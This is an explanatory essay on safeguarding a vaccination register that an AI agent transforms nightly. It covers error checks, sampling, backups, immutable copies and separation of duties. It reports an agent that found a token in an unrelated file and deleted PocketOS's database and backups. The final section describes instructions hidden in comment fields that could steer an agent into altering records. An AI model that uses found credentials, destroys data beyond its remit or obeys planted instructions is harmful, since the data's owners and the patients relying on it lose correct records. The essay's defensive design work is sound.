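Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on automated monitoring of accounting systems lists limit checks on values alongside searches for gaps and duplicates. In the register, a rule against future dates catches only half of the dates whose day and month were swapped. A better rule would require each dose to fall within the seven days before its file arrived. A swap moves a date by at least 27 days, so this rule would catch all 132. It would also flag correct entries from a clinic that had been offline for two weeks and miss a date that was wrong by one day.

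Rules test whether a value is plausible, so they miss the many wrong values that are plausible. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, inserts errors into tool outputs while keeping the expected format. These errors include a changed category, a different number and outdated information.

Rules can also apply to an agent's operations. RADAR, a runtime that Yan and colleagues built, stops a join that lacks a pairing condition. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", but only after it has listed every value in the column. Wrong transformations affected 3.7% of the results RADAR delivered, compared with 12.4% for DS-STAR. Errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A filter for the wrong year is harder for a program to detect than one that matches nothing. RADAR also explores files differently from DS-STAR, so its checks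 may not account for the whole improvement.

### How many records to compare with the original

Comparing an entry with the clinic's file can expose errors that no rule anticipated. If a share p of entries is wrong, one random entry is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random entries are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one error with 95% probability, this must fall to 0.05, which gives:

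n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, n is about 3/p.

| Share of wrong entries | Example | Entries to check |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Swapped dates over a year | 7 |
| 1% | 100 wrong entries a night | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 wrong entries a night | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 2 wrong entries a night | About 15,000 |

The seven entries have to come from the whole year. If clinics report each dose on the day they give it, a check of 7,000 new entries on 20 April would miss the fault, while a check of one new entry on 3 April would reveal it. Checking a few entries every night will therefore expose this fault much sooner than checking a large sample once a year.

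Reviewers also need to sample from both the register and the clinics' files. Checking register entries against the files can reveal entries that are wrong or invented, but not a dose that the agent dropped. To find a dropped dose, reviewers have to pick doses from the clinics' files and look for each one in the register.

A program can compare all 10,000 dates if it converts the originals itself, so sampling is mainly for comparisons that need human judgment. The program's author must know that the clinics write the day first, because a program that repeats the agent's mistake will confirm every wrong date.

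### Rare but severe errors

Random sampling works badly for rare errors, however serious they are. If a random sample of 300 entries from the million-entry register contains no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, but the register could still contain almost 10,000 wrong entries. If only one entry is wrong, and it shows an unvaccinated child as vaccinated against measles, reviewers would have to read 950,000 entries for a 95% chance of finding it.

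Tests of an agent before deployment have the same weakness. In the DELEGATE-52 experiments of Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost at least 10 points in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. By the formula, an owner would need to test 45 documents for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure. With ten documents, the owner would see none about half the time.

Reviewers can find errors with fewer checks by concentrating on the entries most likely to be wrong. Suppose two of the register's 40 nightly merges are wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer sampling all new entries at random would have to check about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong merge. If the reviewer sampled only merges, 59 would be enough. Since there are only 40 merges a night, the engineer should check them all.

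Reviewers should also look more closely at changed entries. A program can compare yesterday's register with today's and list every old row that differs. Any change without an event entry needs an explanation. Reviewers might then check patients who are due for a dose next week, because doctors will soon act on those entries. They should still check a small random sample of everything else, in case there are errors where nobody expected them. To estimate an overall error rate from these checks, they must weight each group by its share of the register. For example, a 5% error rate among merges affects only 0.02% of a night's entries.

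### Planted records

Auditors have long tested accounting systems with invented records whose correct results they know. According to Gaodun's *Specific Aspects of Auditing in a Computer-Based Environment*, study material for accountancy exams, running test data separately protects the client's accounts, but the system may not treat it like live data. The alternative is an integrated test facility, such as a dummy supplier whose transactions go through the normal runs. Lainhart and Snyder, auditors at the US government's audit office, developed a version that tests the controls and performance of an entire computer system.

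The register could receive 20 entries a night from a fictional clinic, including a dose dated the 3rd of a month, entries for two women with the same name and birthday, and one dose sent twice. A program outside the agent's control would compare the results with the known answers. It would also have to keep the fictional patients out of statistics and reminders. Their names should look ordinary, since an agent might treat "Test Patient" differently.

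Planting known entries catches faults that affect every record of a certain kind, if someone thought to plant an entry of that kind. It is poor at catching random faults. If the agent corrupts one entry in a thousand at random, it has a 2% chance of hitting any of the 20 planted entries on a given night.

The system in *Data Agents* generates its own test data before a full run. This data imitates the structure and awkward cases of the real data but is small enough for a person or a model to work out the correct result. An agent that misreads the clinics' date format will probably misread it in the test too, so a person should supply the expected answers.

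### Reversing a transformation

If a transformation is reversible, a program can undo it and check whether the result matches the original. This exposes lost information, such as dropped rows or shortened names. DELEGATE-52 relies on the same idea, and Laban and colleagues list its limits. The return step might repair an error by accident, and a model that does only part of an edit has less to reverse. GPT-5.4 classified 16.7% of 12,409 editing steps as only partly carried out.

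Dates with the day and month swapped can pass this test. The agent's program misreads 03/04/2026, which means 3 April, as 4 March, and a reverse program that writes the month first turns 4 March back into 03/04/2026. When the first number can't be a month, the agent's program reads it as the day, so it correctly reads 13/04/2026 as 13 April. But the reverse program writes that as 04/13/2026, so the test flags a correct date. A reverse program that writes the day first would turn 4 March into 04/03/2026 and catch the error.

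Reversal does not help with merges. If the pipeline keeps both entries, it can undo a wrong merge as easily as a right one.

### Ruling out wrong joins

Knowing a table's grain, the level of detail that each row represents, can help prevent some double counts before the pipeline reads any data. In the register, the table of doses has one row per patient, vaccine and date. A table of phone numbers has one row per patient and number. If an agent joins them by patient to send reminders, a patient with two numbers will have every dose listed twice. A test in which every patient has one number would not reveal the duplication.

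Karayannidis gives rules for computing the grain of a result from the table definitions alone. If tables with grains G₁ and G₂ are joined on columns J, the result has the grain G₁ ∪ (G₂ − J). Here that is {patient, vaccine, date} ∪ ({patient, number} − {patient}), or {patient, vaccine, date, number}. The result has a row for each combination of dose and phone number, so counting rows no longer counts doses.

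*Pipeline Denotational Design* turns these rules into a set of about 30 operations from which an engineer or agent builds a pipeline. Its ordinary lookup join accepts a second table only if each row can have at most one match. Allowing several matches requires a different operation that declares the finer grain. The deployed checker verifies the design and produces an evidence document for a person to review. A stricter version uses machine-checked proofs.

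The evidence so far consists mainly of two real bugs. In one, every file repeated each order's complete list of items, and an item the sender had removed stopped appearing. The pipeline kept the latest row for each item, so it never deleted the removed one. The register would have the same problem if a clinic withdrew a mistaken dose by leaving it out of a patient's new list. Experienced engineers had written both bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced them when given the specification without a typed design. The system is in production use, but a planned comparison of pipelines built with and without it has no results yet.

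The guarantee covers only what the specification states. In the orders example, an engineer who described each row as a separate event would get a design that passes the checks but still has the bug. Swapped dates also pass, because they leave the grain unchanged. *Pipeline Denotational Design* lists joins that lose rows among the defects it catches at design time, but Karayannidis concedes in *Grain Theory* that the rules can only show where such losses might occur. A program must still check that incoming data meet the design's assumptions.

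### Auditing the computation behind an answer

A wrong computation can give the right answer by luck. If an agent fails to exclude withdrawn doses, its total is correct until a clinic withdraws one. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) therefore proposes auditing the computation as well as the answer. The agent fills in an "execution contract" that lists the tables, filters, join keys and formulas it will use. The contract should be explicit and executable, refer to columns that exist, and perform the operations the user asked for. Rerunning it on the same data should give the same result, the final answer should follow from that result, and a reviewer should be able to inspect all of it.

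Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions with three prompts. The model gave 66 correct answers in 300 attempts, and 35 of those answers came from computations that failed the audit. That share ranged from 45.8% to 59.1% across the prompts, but with so few correct answers the differences could be due to chance. Some of the 35 computations may have been sound, because the checker also rejects valid queries that it can't match to the reference query.

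Passing the audit was weak evidence of a correct answer. Of the 122 computations that passed, 31 (25%) gave the right answer, compared with 20% of those that failed. The checker also needed a correct query for each question, which nobody has when an agent takes on a new task. A nightly job is easier to check, because an engineer can write the contract once and specify that dates have the day first. If the agent writes both the contract and the program, the two can match and still be wrong.

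### Language models as checkers

Some errors depend on meaning, such as a comment that loses a warning when an agent shortens it. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building tests of data agents, assigns nine types of error to a rule engine and five to a model, Claude Opus 5.5. This division is sensible because a rule gives the same result every time.

Laban and colleagues used 9,851 documents to test how well general-purpose checks could replace the scoring programs they had written for each domain. GPT-5.4 did best as a judge, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those of the programs. The correlation fell to 0.47 among documents close to the original in length, where missing text was not an obvious clue. Squaring 0.47 gives about 22%, which is why they say that generic methods capture at most 25% of the variance in their metric. Squaring the full-sample correlation gives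 about 40%. Measures of text overlap penalized harmless rewording, while the model tended to overrate damaged documents that looked right. Newer models may judge better, but overrating such documents is a serious fault in a checker meant to find silent corruption.

A checker can also rely on a summary more than the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether four models could find answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The models were given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs they were also given an entry from a list of replacements. The researchers had removed half the links from that list. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught.

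| Model | From the texts alone | With a record wrongly saying "in force" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When the first three models were warned that the record was incomplete, they again caught most of the errors they had been missing, but they also raised false alarms again. When the list was correct, the models did about as well as a simple lookup, so a model is unnecessary if the list is complete. The study covers only one collection of documents, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Its results still suggest giving the register's checker the clinics' files and the converted entries, but not the agent's report that all 10,000 conversions succeeded.

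### Matching checks to errors

The table applies these checks to the register's four kinds of silent error.

| Error | Best checks | Checks that help under some conditions | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, such as a swapped date | A control total from the clinics; a rule linking the dose date to the arrival date | A random sample, if the error is common; planted records with such dates; reversal with the correct date format | Row counts; grain rules |
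| Wrong merge | Human review of every merge | Planted patients with the same name and birthday, if the fault is systematic; a model that sees both original entries | Row counts; reversal; grain rules; usually a small random sample |
| Dropped rows | A count for each clinic; reversal | A sample drawn from the clinics' files; planted records from a clinic that is not on the list | Rules for individual records; a sample drawn from the register |
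| Double count | A rule against two identical doses; row counts | Grain rules, if a join caused it; planted duplicates | Rules that look at one record at a time; tests where every patient has only one match |

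## How many copies are enough, and how must they differ?

Finding a wrong merge or a missing table helps only if a good copy of the data still exists. Suppose there are three copies of the vaccination register, each with a 1% chance of loss in a given year. If they fail independently and nobody replaces a lost copy during the year, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one credential can delete all three, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that an agent or a person misuses it, total loss becomes about a thousand times more likely.

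| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Three copies, independent faults only | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three copies, one credential can delete all of them | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four copies, one credential can delete all of them | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three copies, one credential can delete two and nobody can delete the third | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Three copies, each with its own credential | About 1 in 750,000 |

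The fourth copy adds almost nothing, because the credential accounts for nearly all of the risk. Putting one copy out of the credential's reach makes total loss about 90 times less likely. The last row assumes that misuse of one credential doesn't make misuse of the others more likely. That would be wrong if all three passwords were in a folder the agent can read. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in an unrelated file.

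Over longer periods, independent copies protect the data only if somebody replaces the ones that fail. If nobody replaces failed copies for 30 years, each copy has a 26% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three is 1.8%. That chance falls to about 0.003% if somebody checks the copies at the end of each year and replaces any that have failed.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) models how delay in noticing a fault affects the risk of data loss. A visible fault, such as a dead disk, is noticed immediately. A latent fault occurs long before anyone detects it, as with a decayed bit or a file that somebody overwrote by accident and nobody has opened since.

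The basic model has two copies. When one fails, a window of vulnerability opens, and it closes when somebody has detected and repaired the fault. If the other copy fails during the window, the data are gone. When latent faults are the main problem, the model gives:

mean time to data loss = α × ML² / (MDL + MRL)

ML is the mean time until a latent fault occurs, MDL the mean time from the fault to its detection, and MRL the mean time to repair it. The correlation factor α is 1 when the copies fail independently, and it gets smaller the more one copy's failure hastens the other's. ML is squared because data loss takes two faults. The first occurs after ML on average, and the chance that the second occurs before the first is detected and repaired is (MDL + MRL) / (α × ML).

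In the paper's example, a disk suffers a latent fault once every 280,000 hours on average, and a repair takes 20 minutes. Audits take place every four months, so a fault goes undetected for two months on average, or 1,460 hours.

| Audits | α | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32 years | 79.0% |
| Three a year | 1 | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| Three a year | 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% |

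The formula doesn't apply to the first row, because without audits the window stays open so long that a second fault is almost certain to fall inside it. The data therefore last about as long as the first latent fault takes to occur.

Baker and colleagues also calculated how much each extra copy helps if every fault is detected immediately. Each one multiplies the mean time to data loss by the correlation factor α times the ratio of the mean time between faults to the mean repair time. For a disk that fails once in 1.4 million hours, the result is a factor of 4.2 million if the copies are independent, but only 10 under the strongest correlation the paper considers.

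Correlated failures often have mundane causes. In a collection of 368 disks at Berkeley, a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts over six months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a New York data centre's backup site across the river took over as planned, but staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually could not keep running without them. An administrator's mistake can also affect every copy they control. The British Library therefore arranged its storage so that no administrator could affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues thought this probably worked better than requiring two administrators to approve a dangerous action, because in a crisis both may make the same mistake.

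The model represents correlation as a single number, which its creators call a vast simplification, and they had little data on how often latent faults occur. The years in the table are therefore not forecasts. The advice to audit often and keep copies independent is more robust because it follows from the structure of the formula.

### Five copies, or eight

*Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2019) extended this work with hundreds of thousands of simulations. Three copies audited yearly lost fewer documents than five unaudited copies. Five copies audited yearly were enough to protect a collection from disk faults for over a century, across the whole range of disk quality that Altman and Landau considered plausible.

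This was no longer enough when whole storage services could fail, for instance because a company went bankrupt or a billing error closed an account. Five copies with yearly audits then survived for decades only if half of the services lasted at least eight to ten years, which Altman and Landau call optimistic. Spreading the same audit over four quarters, which meant contacting every service four times a year, greatly improved survival.

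In the harshest simulations, where shocks destroyed three services at once, even nine copies with monthly audits could not prevent total loss, but eight copies with weekly audits might. Weekly audits find a dead service sooner, which leaves more time to replace its copy before the next shock. Each audit takes little work because it only has to retrieve a few documents from each service to show that the service still works.

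An audit must eventually cover every document. If an archive checks a fresh random 10% each month, 28% of its documents will go unchecked for a year. Checking a different twelfth of the collection each month takes less effort and covers every document within the year.

These simulations concern collections that libraries want to keep for generations. The register needs protection over a shorter period, and its greatest danger is an account with too much power. Moving the third copy to a different administrator would probably protect the register more than adding a fifth copy.

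### How libraries check each other's copies

LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) is a system in which libraries preserve electronic journals without a central administrator. Each library runs its own computer, called a peer, and collects its own copy from the publisher. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes how the peers find and repair damage. The peers normally check one year of a journal at a time.

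1. At a random time, about once every three months, a peer calls a poll on one of its journal years. It invites a random sample of the other peers it has recently dealt with.
2. Each invited peer that is free to vote computes a new hash, a kind of checksum, of its own copy. The computation includes random values chosen for this poll, so a peer that has lost the file can't reuse an old answer.
3. The first peer performs the same computation on its own copy and counts how many votes agree.
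4. If nearly all agree, it keeps its copy and schedules the next poll.
5. If nearly all disagree, it treats its copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the peers that disagreed, and counts again.
6. If the result lies in between, it raises an alarm and changes nothing. People at the libraries then compare the copies and look for the cause.

Suppose ten peers vote and the system tolerates a minority of two. Eight or more agreeing votes confirm the copy, two or fewer lead to a repair, and three to seven trigger the alarm. Random decay rarely produces a split vote, because it damages different files in different libraries. A split therefore suggests that something has altered many copies in the same way.

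Maniatis and colleagues made the system slow on purpose, reasoning that an archive exists to prevent change and so never needs to change quickly. An attacker can corrupt a library's copy through the protocol only when that library's peer calls a poll, and more computing power can't make the next poll come sooner. Peers must also do a lot of computation to take part. A newly discovered peer normally has to cast a valid but uncounted vote before its votes can count.

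In simulations, the researchers gave an attacker immediate control of a third of the peers. Decades of further attacks raised the probability that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most another 3.5%. The design assumes that peers run several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw doesn't expose them all.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one request to Railway, and the deletion began at once. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's other safeguards instead "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". LOCKSS slows down even its own repairs.

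The register could use this scheme for the clinics' original files, which should never change, but not for its live tables, which change every night. Each clinic would send its nightly file to the register and to several regional health offices, and their computers would compare fresh hashes every week. Three holders are enough to identify one damaged copy by two votes to one, but more are needed if a holder might lie. Altman and Landau give the minimum as 3s + 1 for s dishonest participants, which means four holders if one is dishonest and seven if two are.

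The offices must get their files directly from the clinics. In LOCKSS, agreement is good evidence because the libraries collected their copies separately. If the agent distributed the converted entries instead, every office would hold 4 March for a dose given on 3 April, and the vote would be unanimous. A correction made at only one office would lose the vote, and the system's repair would restore the wrong date.

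LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that all the copies are in danger if one organization, software installation or group of staff controls them all. A single AI agent that looked after every office's copy would create the same danger.

### When every copy has the same error

A replica is a second live copy that follows every change to the first. It keeps the register available when a disk fails, but it also copies an agent's mistakes, often within seconds. If an agent swaps dates in the register, having three replicas doesn't help, because all three will contain the swapped dates. A backup preserves an earlier state, so its value depends on its age.

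Suppose the agent makes an error on day 0 and someone finds it on day 45.

| What the register keeps | Number of copies | Oldest state available on day 45 | Is there a clean copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three live replicas | 3 | Day 45 | No |
| Nightly backups for 30 days | 30 | Day 15 | No |
| Nightly backups for 60 days | 60 | 15 days before the error | Yes, from the night before the error |
| Nightly backups for a month, monthly ones for a year | 42 | About a year old | Yes, up to a month older than the error |

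All 30 nightly backups contain the error, because the oldest is from day 15, two weeks after the error occurred. Storing each of them in ten places would give 300 copies with the same error. Backups must be kept for longer than it takes people to detect an error and then stop the next scheduled deletion.

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2024, gives the schedule in the last row as an example. The schedule reaches back a year with 42 backups, fewer than the 60 in the nightly schedule. At a kilobyte per entry, a backup of a million entries takes about a gigabyte, so 42 are cheap to store. The disadvantage is the gap between monthly copies. If the last clean copy dates from 31 days before the error, the register has to reload 76 nights of data, or 760,000 entries, from the clinics' files. Without those files, restoring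 the backup would remove the error but also lose those entries.

The NCSC advises organizations to keep backups for a fixed time rather than keep a fixed number of them, because an attacker could make many corrupt backups in quick succession to push out the good ones. An agent could do the same by accident. If the register keeps the latest 30 backups and the agent makes 30 more in one night by retrying a failing job, every earlier backup is lost.

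With better checks, the register can keep its backups for less time. A control total from the clinics exposes swapped dates the same night, so yesterday's backup is enough. A wrong merge can go unnoticed until even the oldest monthly backup contains it, so for merges the register has to rely on the original entries it keeps.

### Rules of thumb for copies

Many organizations follow the 3-2-1 rule, which is to keep three copies of an important file, one primary and two backups, on two types of media, with one copy at another site. *Data Backup Options* (2012), from the US government cybersecurity centre NCCIC, recommends the rule and credits it to a 2009 book on managing digital photographs. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *3-2-1 Backup Rule* (2018) recommends it to records managers and describes it as closely related to the LOCKSS approach.

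The rule protects well against fire, theft and failing disks. PocketOS would not have met it, because the backups the agent deleted were on the same volume as the database. But an organization can meet the rule and remain exposed. A register with a database in the cloud, a backup on another storage medium and a third copy in a different city meets all three conditions, even if the agent's account can delete every copy.

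NDSA's *Levels of Digital Preservation* (2019) is more detailed. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance, an association of institutions that preserve digital material, sets out four levels in each of five areas. Three of the areas bear on copies:

| Level | Storage | Integrity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two complete copies in separate locations | Verify the checksums that came with the content, or create them | Decide which people and programs may read, write, move and delete content |
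| 2 | Three copies, at least one in a separate geographic location | Verify checksums whenever content moves, and keep a copy of the checksums elsewhere | Document these permissions and apply them |
| 3 | At least one copy facing a different disaster threat, and one on a different type of media | Verify at fixed intervals, audit on demand, and document the results | Log which person or program did what |
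| 4 | At least three copies, each facing a different disaster threat, with as much variety in storage as possible | Verify after particular events, and repair or replace damaged content | Review the logs periodically |

An organization can be at different levels in different areas. If the register had copies in three distant cities but no list of what its agent may delete, it would be strong on storage but below level 1 on control. The levels cover programs as well as people, so they are easy to apply to an agent. Level 4 storage also aims to avoid single points of failure. Read strictly, this rules out a credential that can delete every copy, but that isn't explicit in the matrix, and an assessor who looks only at places and media could miss it.

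NDSA (2026) released version 2.1 in March, with small changes to the wording of storage levels 1 and 4 and a new guide to environmental sustainability. It emphasizes that not every organization needs to reach level 4 in every area. This is sensible advice for the register, because its managers would gain more from reaching level 3 in all three areas than from reaching level 4 in storage alone.

### Copies that the agent can't delete

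Nobody, including an administrator, can alter or delete an immutable copy before a set date. The storage service enforces this regardless of the agent's reasoning or commands. The NCSC recommends blocking all changes to a backup once it exists, with a retention period that the owner sets in advance. It also suggests refusing destructive requests from every customer account. These accounts include those used by backup software and security scanners, so the rule would also cover the register's agent. Exceptional deletions would need approval through a separate channel.

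How long a backup stays immutable matters as much as whether it is immutable. A backup locked for 30 days doesn't help with an error that people discover after 45. If the register was already corrupt when it was copied, the lock preserves the agent's mistakes along with the correct entries.

Products differ in how firmly they enforce the date. CRA, a consulting firm, warns that someone with high-level administrative access can often change the settings so that backups expire early. It also argues that a "virtual air gap", a separation that exists only in software, is not a true security boundary. Before relying on the lock, the register's managers should therefore try to delete a test backup with the most powerful account they have.

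Immutability also doesn't help if nobody can read the copy. If the backups are encrypted and the agent deletes the only key, every copy becomes unreadable. Altman and Landau recommend at least four copies of each key, monthly checks, and separate administrators for the keys and the data. The NCSC suggests printing a master key on paper and locking it away. It also warns that an attacker can disable all of a customer's accounts, leaving the backups intact but inaccessible. The owner should therefore arrange another means of access with the provider beforehand.

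No command can reach an offline copy, such as a disk that someone disconnects after each backup. The UK's Department for Education tells schools to keep at least one offline copy and to use separate passwords for cloud backups. Baker and colleagues preferred online copies because retrieving and mounting a tape for an audit takes time and can damage the tape. They were mainly worried about decay over decades, while the advice to schools is about attacks. The register could address both concerns with an online copy that a program audits every week and an offline copy that a person connects once a month.

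An agent can also leave the register without backups by stopping them without telling anyone. The NCSC wants the service to raise an alert when backups stop, or when someone requests a mass deletion or changes the retention period. The alert has to reach a person through a route that doesn't depend on the organization's own systems.

### Does the backup restore?

A restore drill rebuilds the records from a backup and checks them against what they should contain. Grigorev, who lost his course platform's database, had never fully tested his backups. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is common, although most of it comes from companies that sell backup or recovery products.

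In a Veeam survey, 28% of organizations hit by ransomware in the previous year recovered all the affected data, and 44% recovered less than three quarters of it, according to Tech Observer. Petri's *Most Organizations Fail to Fully Recover After Ransomware Attacks* reports that these organizations restored 72% of the affected data on average. The figures don't apply directly to ordinary restores, because ransomware attackers often target the backups deliberately. An agent clearing disk space doesn't, but if it has too much access, it can still damage the backups and leave its owner unable to recover all the data.

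Quest Software (2026) asked 650 managers and practitioners how often they test disaster recovery for identity systems, which control who can log in. Fewer than a quarter tested every six months, and 24% never did. This matters for other records too, because staff can't start a restore if they can't log in.

Keepit, another backup company, analysed activity on its own service instead of asking customers. SecurityBrief reports that about 90% of restores were single-file downloads, and that major cloud outages did not lead customers to test more. Customers restored productivity applications such as Microsoft 365 four times as often as identity systems, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026). Downloading one file shows that the service works, but not that anyone can rebuild a database whose tables must agree with each other. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) describes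 teams that can restore their systems, but not in the order they need to resume work.

None of these sources gives a failure rate for restores after an agent's mistake. Kaya and colleagues restored from backups they had just made, so their experiment can't show how many backups still work after a year without being checked.

CRA suggests restoring a random sample every month and simulating the loss of a whole server every quarter. Baker's model offers a way to compare such intervals. If a backup breaks at a random moment and only a drill reveals it, the fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, or about 45 days with quarterly drills and 15 with monthly ones. During that time the register has one fewer working copy than its managers think.

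For a monthly drill, an engineer could rebuild the register from the immutable copy on a separate machine, using an account the agent can't access. She would load the files the clinics have sent since the backup, time the process, and compare the result with the live register. She should also compare it with counts and control totals from the clinics, because a backup made after the agent swapped the dates will match the live register.

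## Which powers should no single agent hold?

The engineer runs the monthly restore drill from an account that the agent can't access. If the agent could shorten the lock on the backups or fill in the drill's results, the drill would prove much less. Accountants addressed this problem long before computers with separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. A clerk who can order goods, confirm their delivery and approve the payment can pay his own company for goods that never arrive. If three clerks each handle one step, he needs at least one accomplice. The division also catches honest mistakes, because the clerk at the loading dock counts the boxes instead of copying the number from the order.

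### Clark and Wilson's model

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned such practices into rules for software. Military computer security was mainly about keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses worry more about unauthorized changes to their data. The paper prompted a workshop that October, which laid a foundation for defining a model of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

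The Clark-Wilson model separates protected data, whose integrity matters, from everything else, including whatever arrives from outside. Only certified procedures may change protected data. These are programs that somebody has examined and found to leave valid data valid. Verification procedures test whether the data are valid at a given moment, as an accountant does by checking that the books balance. Several rules connect these parts:

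- The system lists which user may run which procedure on which data. A permission therefore reads "may run the date conversion on tonight's batch", not "may write to the register".
- Every procedure adds enough detail to a log for someone to reconstruct what it did, and nobody can overwrite the log.
- A procedure that takes in outside data must either turn it into valid protected data or reject it, whatever the data contain.
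- Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

A language model can't be a certified procedure in this sense. The certifier would have to show that the model keeps the vaccination register valid for every possible input, but the agent works out its steps anew each night and reads text written by strangers. The agent can be a user that runs certified procedures, or a programmer whose work someone else certifies. The event entry for 3 April shows that the nightly agent ran version 14 of a program called convert_dates. If the agent could write version 15 and run it on live data the same night, it would be certifying its own work. M. Holm, the register manager, can approve version 15, but then her account shouldn't be able to run it.

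These rules don't guarantee that the certifier is competent. If M. Holm reads the program but doesn't notice that it takes the month first, the dates will be wrong even though everyone followed the model. A verification procedure that uses the clinics' control totals would catch the mistake. Collusion also defeats the division of duties, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who works together, which makes it hard to arrange an accomplice in advance.

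### What NIST's catalogue asks for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, also known as SP 800-53, is the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their safeguards. Four of its entries bear directly on the register:

| Control | What it requires | Example in the register |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify the duties that need different people, and set permissions to match | The administrator who grants the agent's permissions does not manage its logs |
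| AC-6, least privilege | Give users, and processes acting for them, only the access their tasks need | The agent can write to the night's branch but not to the live tables |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion | A separate system receives the log, and the agent cannot delete anything there |
| CP-9(7), dual authorization | Have two qualified people carry out any destruction of specified backups | Two named employees approve each list of expired backups |

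AC-6 covers processes, but AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals". An organization could therefore comply with the wording of AC-5 by separating its employees' duties while one agent performs all of them. The backup control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, more clearly requires human approval. It calls for two people with the expertise to judge whether a deletion follows policy, so two agents approving each other's requests would not meet it. It also suggests rotating the two people to reduce the risk of collusion. AU-9 has a similar option for logs. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces an older wording of it, which requires two authorized people to approve moving or deleting audit information.

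NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. On 20 October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases, with no draft for either. The project's January discussion draft (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI. NIST had just renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" because a September executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

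A related NIST project on agents' identities is also at an early stage. In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked organizations how they might identify an agent and what information about it is essential. Blog posts on the subject followed in August and October. For now, the register's managers have to apply the general controls themselves.

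### Dividing the register's work

The register could divide its work among six identities, each with its own account:

| Identity | Who or what uses it | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A fixed program | Store each clinic's file once and compute its checksum | Change or delete a stored file |
| Transformation | The agent | Read the clinics' files and write to the night's branch | Write to the live register, the backups or the log |
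| Publication | A fixed program, once the engineer approves | Merge the approved branch into the live register | Edit the branch |
| Backup | A fixed program | Read the live register and add a backup | Delete a backup or shorten its lock |
| Deletion | A fixed program, once two people approve | Delete what is on the approved list | Change the list or write new records |
| Audit | A separate program and a reviewer from outside the team | Read everything and write its own findings | Change records, permissions or backups |

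Only transformation needs a language model, because only that step involves interpreting untidy data. Copying a file or deleting the items on a list takes a few lines of code, and using an agent there adds risk with little benefit. An organization that uses agents for the other steps anyway should keep the same boundaries.

The permissions a database offers may not match these roles. Kaya and colleagues couldn't use MongoDB's standard read-write role for the restricted accounts in their experiment, because it also allows a user to drop a whole collection of records. According to Cassandra's documentation, permission to modify a table includes permission to empty it. The register's managers should therefore test what each account can do instead of relying on the name of its role.

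A small team may not have enough people for every approval. If the register has only two employees, someone at a regional health office could give the second approval for deletions. This would take little time if expired records and backups come up for deletion once a month.

### Combinations to avoid

It is dangerous to let one agent both transform records and delete backups. Suppose the agent starts swapping dates on 3 April and the backup storage fills up three weeks later. The agent might free space by deleting the oldest backups, which are the only ones with the correct dates. Each action looks routine, but together they destroy the correct records and the backups needed to restore them. Letting the agent delete the clinics' original files as well would be even worse, because nobody could then redo the conversion.

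Letting one agent both read untrusted records and write to live ones is also risky, because an instruction hidden in a comment field could lead it to change the register. Least privilege did little against such instructions in the database experiment. Staging helps by letting the agent write only to a branch, but a hidden instruction could still lead it to put plausible false dates there.

A stricter arrangement splits the work again. One agent, which has no write access, reads the comments and fills in a form with fixed fields for the date, vaccine and dose number. A program checks the form and passes it to a second agent that can change records. The date field can contain a wrong date but not an instruction, so no outsider's free text reaches the second agent.

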